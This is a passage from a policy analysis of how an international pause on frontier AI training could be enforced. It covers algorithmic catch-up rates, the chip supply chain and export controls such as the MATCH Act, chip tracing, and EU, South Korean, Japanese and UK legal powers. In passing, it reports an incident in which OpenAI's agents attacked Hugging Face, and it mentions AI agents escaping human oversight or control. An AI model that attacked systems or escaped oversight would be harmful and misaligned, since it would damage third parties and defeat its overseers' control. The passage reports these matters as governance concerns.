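Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra computing power, and b measures the quality of its methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Across the three families, that factor ranged from 1 to 50, and each family has only four models. The analysis also left out distilled models, which an outside country would want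 to use.

The highest estimates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses a more direct method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it finds the least computing power that had been enough to reach that score by each date, then fits a line to those amounts. The computing power needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. These estimates most closely match an outside state's situation because they measure catch-up after someone else has already reached the score, and they include the benefits of distillation.

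These estimates are also the least reliable. The individual lines range from a twofold fall to a 30,000-fold fall, and some are based on only two or three models. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 were driving the results, but withdrew the claim after a rerun without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model still gave falls of 16-fold and 44-fold. The commenter still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks. But MIRI and the commenter made similar forecasts for one test case, a 20-fold fall over the following year and a fall of about 13-fold, respectively.

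Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all three estimates and gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It also mentions a criticism that the threefold estimate wrongly assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The 1.5-fold row in the table is therefore not absurdly pessimistic.

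### Would methods keep improving during a pause?

All these rates come from years in which the leaders kept training larger models, and some of the progress may have depended on that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If the best innovations save more in larger runs, then much of the apparently steady progress in methods came from training larger models. The paper concludes that limits on computing power, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. It also finds that larger developers gain more from new algorithms, which would put an outsider with 10,000 chips at a disadvantage.

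The evidence for this is thin, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests another explanation, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. An outside laboratory with few chips would look for methods that suit small runs, and it might find them. Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured progress came from better training data, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Progress of that kind might continue on a modest cluster.

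The speed of catch-up also depends on who develops new methods. Google and OpenAI developed most of the notable innovations of recent years, including large transformer models, scaling laws and reasoning models. If they stopped their research as well as their large training runs, outsiders would lose their main source of new methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that smaller developers still catch up in the long run as long as the progress that everyone shares doesn't fall to zero. A pause may not last that long, though. Catch-up would probably be fast at first, while outsiders learned what the leaders already knew, and then slow down as they had to make more discoveries themselves.

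### What the open-weight lag measures

Another common measure is how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the ECI. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on some skills, including six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026 and about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although some of the difference may come from how outside companies run the open models.

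The four-month lag of the best open-weight models does not mean that an outside country could match paused leaders that quickly. Most of these models are Chinese, so the companies that achieved this short lag would also have to stop. A French or Korean developer could start from their last release, but it would not have the staff or chips of a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. Open-weight developers have also been able to learn from the leaders' new models, which showed them what was possible. During a pause, a developer could learn only from the models that leaders released before it began.

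The lag also differs from catch-up time, because it measures how long ago the leaders had the capabilities that open models have now. An outside country could take longer to cover that distance, since the leaders may have had ten times the computing power. Open models are most useful to such a country as a starting point. Even if it had never trained a good model of its own, it could use them to be only several months behind the leaders when the pause began.

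### Matching the frozen level and going past it

MIRI's staff have given quite different estimates of how long a pause would hold without other countries. In its post about states outside an agreement, MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, but expects this to take "many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state". In the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused without global enforcement, they think the next developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". MIRI's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold catch-up progress suggests an even shorter time.

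The estimates differ partly because they are for different countries. The "many years" estimate is for a state with few chips that can't buy more, while the "couple of years" estimate is for the strongest outside developer if nobody tries to stop it. Scher and colleagues cite benchmark scores for their figures, so the figures have the same weakness as the open-weight lag. Both measure the gap between developers while everyone was still advancing.

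The rate of progress explains much of the rest. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could complete in about a month. For a run of that size to match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, methods would have to become 500 times more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, this would take 5.7 years, which is reasonably close to "many years". If it improves 20-fold each year, the rate given as most likely in MIRI's catch-up study, it would take just over two. MIRI's two positions can therefore both be right only if a pause greatly slowed progress, which the draft's restrictions on research are meant to do. MIRI is probably too confident about the "many years", at least for a country that starts with several thousand chips and a recent open-weight model.

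Matching the paused leaders would not by itself produce anything more dangerous than they already had. To defeat the pause, an outside developer would have to go past their level, and much of what makes catching up fast would no longer help. It can't distil a model that doesn't exist, and no ex-employee of a paused company knows how to build one. Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with few chips to keep up: innovating, copying innovations and learning from stronger models. Only innovating can take it beyond the frontier. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, similarly notes that better algorithms may reduce the cost of existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible.

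Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year on their scale, similar to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With computing power held fixed, better methods alone would account for about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. An outside country that had caught up but could not get more chips might therefore advance at roughly half the old pace. This is probably an overestimate, because the 0.3 comes from a period when the world's best-funded laboratories were all looking for better methods.

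Nobody knows how far past the frozen level a developer would have to go to reach superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If it took the equivalent of ten times the leaders' last training run, an outsider with a fixed stock of chips would need another 2.1 years at a = 3, or 5.7 years at a = 1.5. The pause could collapse well before then. MIRI warns that the paused countries might abandon the agreement and resume racing if they learned of a serious attempt and doubted that they could stop it.

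## Which countries could cut off the supply of AI chips?

The US, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could together stop almost any country from adding advanced AI chips. Each has firms that control a chokepoint, a step in production that buyers can't easily replace. These governments could do much less about the chips a country already has. The catch-up times above assumed a fixed stock of chips, and these governments would largely decide whether an outside programme could add to its stock and catch up faster.

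### Who makes an AI chip

Most AI chips start as an American design. Nvidia sells its chips to anyone with a licence to buy them, while Google designs chips mainly for its own data centres. Both use specialised design software, mostly from American companies. Both also have their processors made by a foundry, a factory that produces chips for other companies. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company). According to MIRI, a couple of TSMC's plants make almost all of the world's AI processors.

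TSMC prints the circuit patterns onto discs of silicon called wafers, using ASML's EUV machines for the finest layers. The German company Zeiss makes ASML's high-precision lenses and mirrors (UA.News, *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*), so Germany has some influence over this step too. Many of the machines that coat, etch, clean and test the wafers come from Tokyo Electron and its Japanese competitors, and many others come from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

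Japan also supplies materials such as dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to lay down thin films. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, describe a very competitive world market for the gas, but Japan leads in the ultrapure form that chip factories need. In September 2026 China began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of the gas from Japan, alleging that Japanese companies sell it too cheaply. The Chinese government presumably thinks that Chinese suppliers can replace at least some of the Japanese gas.

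Finally, the processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) placed right beside it. Without this memory, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Only three companies make HBM in large quantities.

The table gives the latest market shares. TSMC's share is from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and its competitors' shares are from ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*. The HBM shares are from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). They add up to 101%, probably because of rounding.

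| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google and others (US) | Vast majority | Huawei (China) |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All commercial sales | None |
| Other equipment | Tokyo Electron (Japan); Applied Materials, Lam, KLA (US) | Differs by type of machine | Chinese toolmakers, mainly for etching and coating |
| Contract manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Samsung (South Korea), 5.9%; SMIC (China), 5.4% |
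| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | CXMT (China), not yet a large supplier |

TSMC's 72.5% share understates its importance for AI, because it covers all foundry work, including simple chips for cars. Chinese foundries have expanded quickly, but mostly in older technology. The three largest together had about 8.5% of the market in the second quarter, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*.

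A substitute may appear soonest for memory. China's CXMT had 9% of the overall DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* describes CXMT's plans for a second factory in Beijing, which should bring the company to about 600,000 wafers a month, not far below Samsung. But HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM, and CXMT hasn't shown that it can make HBM on that scale.

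Most of the substitutes in the table are Chinese. If only the US and its allies imposed an embargo, an outside country could still try to buy chips from Huawei, although Huawei can't make enough even for China. If China joined the pause and stopped these sales too, the country would have almost no other suppliers. MIRI thinks it would then be "virtually impossible" for an outsider to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, which is probably right for the next several years.

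### How denial works at each step, and how soon

The fastest way to cut off a country's supply of AI chips is to block exports of finished chips. The US requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips and applies its rules to Nvidia's chips even when TSMC makes them in Taiwan and another company builds them into servers in Malaysia. If the US refused all licences for a country, legal deliveries would end within days, though the country could still buy from smugglers and rent chips abroad. For most countries other than the US and China, including France, India and the United Arab Emirates, blocking finished chips is the only kind of cutoff that matters in the short term, because they have no factories that make advanced AI chips.

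If South Korea stopped exporting HBM, production of new AI chips would fall sharply once Nvidia and its suppliers used up their stocks, perhaps within months. But this would affect all of Nvidia's customers, including those in countries that had joined the pause. An HBM ban is therefore better suited to limiting world production than to punishing one country, unless that country builds its own AI chips and buys HBM directly.

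Refusing to sell new chipmaking machines takes the longest to have an effect, and buyers who expect a ban can order early. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough of ASML's machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

Withdrawing maintenance could reduce current production because it affects machines that factories already have. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Without them, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+, but some experts cited in ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* expect all the machines to stop working within a year.

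ChinaTalk itself is sceptical. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors, so they could continue without ASML. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. For example, the lasers in lithography machines wear out, and the main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply lasers instead, and unauthorised parts are already actively traded. Output therefore seems more likely to decline gradually than to stop suddenly.

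China is the hardest country to stop by withdrawing maintenance from its chipmaking machines, because it has hundreds of them to take apart for spares and an industry that is learning to copy them. Taiwan and South Korea have more advanced factories but would struggle more without foreign suppliers, which matters if either stayed outside a pause. South Korea could come close to making a complete AI chip at home, since Samsung makes both processors and HBM and Korean start-ups design AI chips. Refusing to sell it Nvidia's chips therefore wouldn't be enough, and the US, the Netherlands and Japan would have to withdraw maintenance as well.

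### Existing chips and new ones

If a country under embargo loses a fraction d of its computing power each year and gets no replacements, the share left after n years is

(1 − d)^n.

An embargo does far more to prevent growth than to reduce present use. If a country's stock of chips loses 10% of its capacity a year, it still has 0.9^3, or 73%, after three years and more than half after six. If the country would otherwise have doubled its stock every year, it would have had eight times its original capacity after three years, so the embargo leaves it with only about 9% of what it might have had.

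There is little public data on how fast AI chips fail, and MIRI gives no rate for the decline it expects. The best public evidence is probably Meta's 2024 fault record for 16,384 H100s that were training its Llama 3 model. In 54 days, faulty chips and faulty chip memory interrupted the run 220 times. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. The real loss was probably lower, because a repair or restart can fix some faults. But a country under embargo might run its chips for longer than Meta did and struggle to get spare parts.

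Companies often retire chips that still work. Large cloud providers typically write off their servers over about five or six years, partly because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. A country that couldn't buy newer chips would have much less reason to retire its old ones.

Chip wear would therefore do little to stop an outside programme from catching up. In the earlier example, a country with 10,000 H100s and methods that improved threefold a year needed 2.2 years to match the paused leaders. Losing 10% of its chips each year would raise that to 2.4 years. If there were no embargo and it could double its stock every year while it waited, it would need 1.7 years, so the embargo would delay it by eight or nine months. For a training run ten times as large, it would need 4.8 years with the embargo and 2.9 without, a delay of almost two years. An embargo is most useful against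 a programme trying to go well past the paused leaders, which is also the more dangerous kind.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict chipmaking equipment

The closest thing to a test of such an embargo is the campaign to keep chipmaking equipment from China. It began in 2019, when the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that prints coarser patterns. Engineers can still make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing each wafer several times, but this takes longer and produces more faulty chips.

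In October 2022 the US restricted its own companies' sales of advanced equipment to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in early 2023 but did not publish it. Both allies then restricted exports under their own laws, without naming China.

In July 2023, Japan's trade ministry began requiring exporters to get a licence for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, under an amended ordinance of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The procedure is easier for exports to 42 friendly countries and territories, while sales to China need individual approval. Japan added more than a dozen semiconductor-related items in April 2025, according to *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

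A Dutch ministerial regulation that took effect in September 2023 required licences to export ASML's more advanced DUV machines, from the NXT:2000 series onward. The EU has a common list of controlled goods with both civilian and military uses, and the regulation relied on EU law that lets member states control other goods for reasons of public security. The government decides on licences case by case, so the rule is not formally a ban.

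Washington considered the Dutch rule too narrow. In October 2023 it began restricting two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, citing the American parts in them. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from two governments. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of these models and copied the relevant American wording into its own rules. The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had done this for Dutch security.

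Large exemptions remained. Chinese companies could still buy many ordinary DUV machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron could also keep servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, including models they could no longer sell there, although the US had barred its own toolmakers from doing so. In December 2024 the US claimed control over more equipment made abroad but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

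### What the controls did to Chinese production

The Dutch controls held back China's most advanced chip production but allowed extensive stockpiling. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Chinese companies accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. By one estimate, these companies now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, which means a large part of the stock arrived after the controls began.

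SMIC uses some of these machines to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips on each Ascend wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC would need twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. But in 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, thought DUV machines could reach the 5-nanometre generation of chips, and perhaps the 3-nanometre one, at a cost that would make no economic sense. A government that wanted AI chips badly enough might still pay that cost.

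Critics say the controls backfired by helping Chinese toolmakers, whose share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from 50% in the spring of 2024 to 27% in early 2026. The Global Times blames Japan's export controls for the drop. That is only partly convincing, because China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022 and stockpiling had made the earlier sales unusually high. Still, companies that can't count on foreign machines have a strong reason to try local ones. An embargo on outside states would give them the same reason, though few have China's engineers or money.

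Seven years after the first refusal, China still has no commercial EUV machines of its own, and ASML denies that it has ever shipped one there. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia) reports that American officials worried in June that one might have arrived. The DUV controls had a much weaker effect because they came in stages, four years or more after the problem was obvious. Countries that planned to enforce a pause by withholding machines would do better to announce and apply the restrictions on the same day.

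### The dispute of 2026

Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a bill called the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close the remaining gaps. It would cover all of ASML's immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water, and end servicing at designated Chinese factories. According to Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, the Senate version would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable rules, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If they missed the deadline and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself.

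It would do so through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the US claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. According to ChinaTalk, machines from both ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on such technology. If the companies disobeyed, the US could fine them, seize assets or cut off their American supplies.

The Dutch government opposes the bill, and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby officials and members of Congress against it. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* reports that he told Bloomberg the Netherlands wants to keep sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but that this must happen "on a voluntary basis". In November his government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc,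 2026). He has since told parliament that if the bill passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it, and that the Netherlands and the EU would consider whether countermeasures were necessary. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

Money is part of the reason. China's share of ASML's sales is falling, from 29.1% in 2025 to an expected level of about 20% in 2026, but ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15%. The company could also face penalties in China, which this year adopted decrees against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. The Dutch can also point out that the US lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

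By early December Congress hadn't decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. A pause that included China would remove some of these objections. The Chinese government would have less reason to punish ASML for obeying rules it had helped write, and Chinese factories could keep using their machines to make ordinary chips. But ASML would also lose business if demand for advanced AI chips fell. Someone would probably have to compensate it, or at least convince the Dutch government that ASML's American competitors were giving up as much.

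### Tracing chips through sales records

The companies that could withhold chips also know a lot about where earlier ones went. This could help verifiers with the basic problem of finding the chips that already exist when a pause starts. To find them, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain tracking with mandatory reporting, intelligence, power consumption data and inspections. They would record each new chip as it leaves the factory, which is feasible because there are few manufacturers.

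Investigators could start with Nvidia's sales records, follow the chips to the companies that build servers, and then ask those companies who their customers are. They could check the totals against records from other countries. Each Nvidia H200 has six stacks of HBM, so if governments had declared one million H200s, the memory makers should have delivered about six million stacks for them. If the memory makers' records showed 6.6 million, the extra 600,000 stacks would be enough for 100,000 undeclared chips, the size of the large cluster in the earlier example. But factories also scrap some stacks and keep others as spares, which might explain a gap of 9%, so serial numbers would be much better evidence than totals.

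Checks of this kind could also reduce distrust. Chinese officials might doubt records that came only from Nvidia and the US government, but consistent records from American, Taiwanese and Korean companies would be much harder to forge. The companies would object to revealing their customers and prices, so inspectors might have to keep this information strictly confidential.

Some tracing is possible even without their cooperation. The broker Bernstein has estimated the two Korean companies' HBM sales from export statistics for the regions where they finish their products (Kwon 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). It put Samsung's sales in the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, and found that 22% of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia. These are only estimates from public data, whereas a government could see the individual customs declarations.

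The Malaysian figure also illustrates the main weakness, which is that trade records show only the first destination. HBM that goes to Malaysia ends up in products that leave again, and resellers and front companies can hide later moves, as the smuggling of servers into China has shown. Sales records also don't show who rents a chip over the internet or what they use it for. Chips from China's own factories would not appear in any foreign company's books. ASML's service staff presumably know roughly how busy its machines there are, but ending maintenance would also end that source of information.

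### Could these countries deny the US itself?

American AI companies depend on foreign factories as much as anyone. If Taiwan forbade TSMC to supply them, most new Nvidia and Google chips would stop arriving within weeks or months. If South Korea stopped exporting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Micron, which has 18% of the market, could supply enough for roughly a fifth of current AI chip production. The Netherlands and Japan would have less immediate influence, because refusing to send new chipmaking machines to the US would not stop TSMC from making Nvidia's chips in Taiwan with the machines it already has.

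The US would also keep its existing chips, which are most of the world's stock. By the arithmetic above, it could go on training large models for years. But it would lose growth, which American companies' plans depend on heavily.

Chip factories in the US would reduce the impact of a Taiwanese cutoff. TSMC already has factories in Arizona and is considering Texas, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣*. The US government could try to keep the Arizona factories running against Taiwan's wishes, although they would need parts and expertise from TSMC. Intel also makes advanced chips in the US. These factories would not quickly replace TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

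The US could also retaliate at nearly every step of the supply chain. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment that needs American maintenance, and they have little chance of replacing all of it with Japanese equipment. ASML gets its light sources from Cymer, in California. Samsung and SK Hynix need American licences to equip their large memory factories in China. The US could also stop selling AI chips to countries that cut off supply. It claims legal authority over foreign products that contain American technology, whereas Dutch law mainly covers goods that leave the Netherlands.

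If both sides carried out their threats, production of advanced AI chips would probably collapse everywhere. That would limit the growth of computing power more thoroughly than most proposals for a pause, but with enormous damage to the countries that started it. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Taiwan also relies on American support against China, which makes it an unlikely country to begin such a fight. (Whether a group of countries could use the threat as a bargaining tool is a separate question.)

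Even the Netherlands, which makes the chipmaking machines that are hardest to replace, has mostly adapted to American demands. Its resistance to the MATCH Act is the strongest so far, but it is about being allowed to keep selling machines to China. Withholding them from the US would be a far bigger step.

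## What could these governments inspect and stop on their own territory?

Officials in the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan can't order a company to stop training an AI model just because the training run is too large. The EU and South Korea can demand information about large models and fine developers that break safety rules. Japan relies on cooperation, and the UK has no law on frontier AI. All four could pass laws allowing them to halt training runs, since the data centres are on their soil, but it would be harder to find out what the computers inside are doing.

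If a company trained a general-purpose model on 10,000 H100s in one of these places, at the speed used in the catch-up calculation, the training run would pass the European legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 29 days. It would pass the South Korean threshold of 10^26 after about nine and a half months.

### The EU: strong powers over models on sale

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", which roughly means the potential for large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so the Commission might hear about the example run within a month of its start.

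The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require the developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

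However, the Act mainly regulates products. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market. The Commission could therefore learn of the example run from a developer that planned to sell the model in Europe, but it couldn't order the developer to stop. If the developer meant to keep the model for its own research, it probably wouldn't have to tell the Commission. The Act also exempts AI for military, defence and national security purposes, so France could train a model for its armed forces without notifying the Commission.

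Development and sale aren't entirely separate. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says a model's life cycle begins when its large pre-training run starts, and it expects developers to manage risks from then on. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed a voluntary code of practice with similar commitments. The Commission could use these duties to ask developers difficult questions about training. If it tried to use them to halt a run, the developer would probably sue and would have a good chance of winning.

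The threat of losing the European market would still matter to a company such as Mistral, but much less to a government-funded laboratory with no customers. Because such a laboratory would have no turnover, its maximum fine would be €15 million, or about 0.2% of the cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus. Some companies also seem willing to do without European customers for a while. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article (Smith, 2026), cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) which found that developers had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU, and 7% in the UK, compared with the US.

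The Commission also depends on companies for much of what it knows. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation of such an incident. California also has a reporting law, but officials there decided the attack fell below its threshold.

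Extending the AI Act to training could take years, since the original took more than three years to get from proposal to law. Article 122 of the EU's main treaty provides a faster procedure for economic emergencies. The EU used it in 2022 to agree on cuts in gas consumption in about two weeks. But the article is about economic difficulties, so using it to halt AI training would be hard to justify. Member states might also object that national security is their own responsibility.

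### South Korea: a right of entry and a tiny fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The decree that implements it sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and adds other conditions, such as the use of the most advanced technology. Article 32 of the Act requires companies with AI systems above the threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

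If the ministry suspects a violation, it can send officials into a company's offices to examine records, and it can order the company to stop or correct the violation (Article 40). The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models gives the Commission access to models and documents but no right to enter a building.

But a large training run is not itself a violation in South Korea. The example run would take more than nine months to reach the threshold, and the Act doesn't require the developer to announce the run beforehand. The Act is aimed at businesses that provide AI to others, so it might not cover a company that used its model only internally. It would not cover a model built only for defence. A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is less than the price of one new H100. The ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least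 the first year.

South Korea requires foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a local representative, so the ministry can at least question someone about a model trained abroad.

### Japan: a duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no compute threshold and no penalties. Article 7 requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government measures, and Article 16 directs the government to study AI developments and cases of harm and to give guidance. The government could ask a company about the example run, but couldn't punish it for refusing to answer.

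An informal request to stop training may work better than it sounds with large Japanese companies, which depend on ministries for licences, subsidies and contracts and have long followed informal guidance. NTT would probably stop a training run if the government asked it to. A foreign cloud company would have less reason to comply, and a start-up whose investors hoped to overtake the leading developers during the pause would have even less.

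### The UK: a cyber security bill that grew

Labour promised "binding regulation" in its 2024 manifesto for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year later, a supporter of regulation complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that there was no bill. The government had still not introduced a bill on frontier AI by early December 2026.

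On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised Parliament a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said he would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Ministers also began to look at how to report serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticises the plans for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also suspects that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as hospitals and power companies.

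A week later the government added a clause on AI to the bill. Commentators disagree about how broad its powers would be. Smith thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and impose sanctions, because a developer could count as a critical supplier if a power company or data centre used its model. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, describes in *Cyber security* a much narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Later regulations will set out the details, after consultation with industry.

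Either way, the clause would do little about the example run, because a laboratory doesn't supply a model to a power company while still training it, and a run that goes as planned causes no incident.

The bill's rules for data centres may be more useful. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, they would cover commercial data centres with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and data centres that a company runs only for its own use if they have at least 10 MW. The communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise them, including those with foreign operators. An H100 uses about 1.3 kW, including its share of the server's power, so 1 MW is enough for roughly 800 H100s and 10 MW for 8,000. In about five weeks, 800 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and 8,000 could complete one of 10^25. Ofcom would therefore know about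 nearly every commercial site that mattered for a pause, but could miss a developer with several thousand chips in its own building. It would check that sites are secure and that they report serious attacks within 24 hours, but not what their chips were computing.

Members of the House of Lords wanted ministers to be able to shut down data centres or AI systems as a last resort. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the government rejected this, saying that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access wouldn't stop people developing or misusing AI elsewhere. This objection is reasonable for a model that runs on American servers, but weak for a training run in Britain, because cutting the power would stop it.

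The clearest proposal for such a power comes from a committee of British MPs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law, including weak controls on training and no power to halt deployment. The committee wants a new AI bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator that can pause high-risk training and testing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. If ministers agreed, Britain would have a stronger power over training than the EU has, but it would still need a way to find the training runs.

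A backbench bill would go further and ban artificial superintelligence. The non-profit ControlAI drafted it, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by getting around or disabling the authorities. Nobody could apply that test to a half-trained model, so in practice the bill's powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", such as the resources used in development, would matter more. The bill is unlikely to become law without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

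In an extreme case, UK ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make emergency regulations that ban specified activities or allow property to be seized. The Act requires an emergency that has happened or is about to happen, and that threatens serious damage to people or to national security. A court might accept that this test was met if an AI system had escaped control, but would be less likely to if a large training run had merely broken an international agreement. The regulations expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and Parliament can reject them sooner.

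### Who has authority over a foreign-owned data centre?

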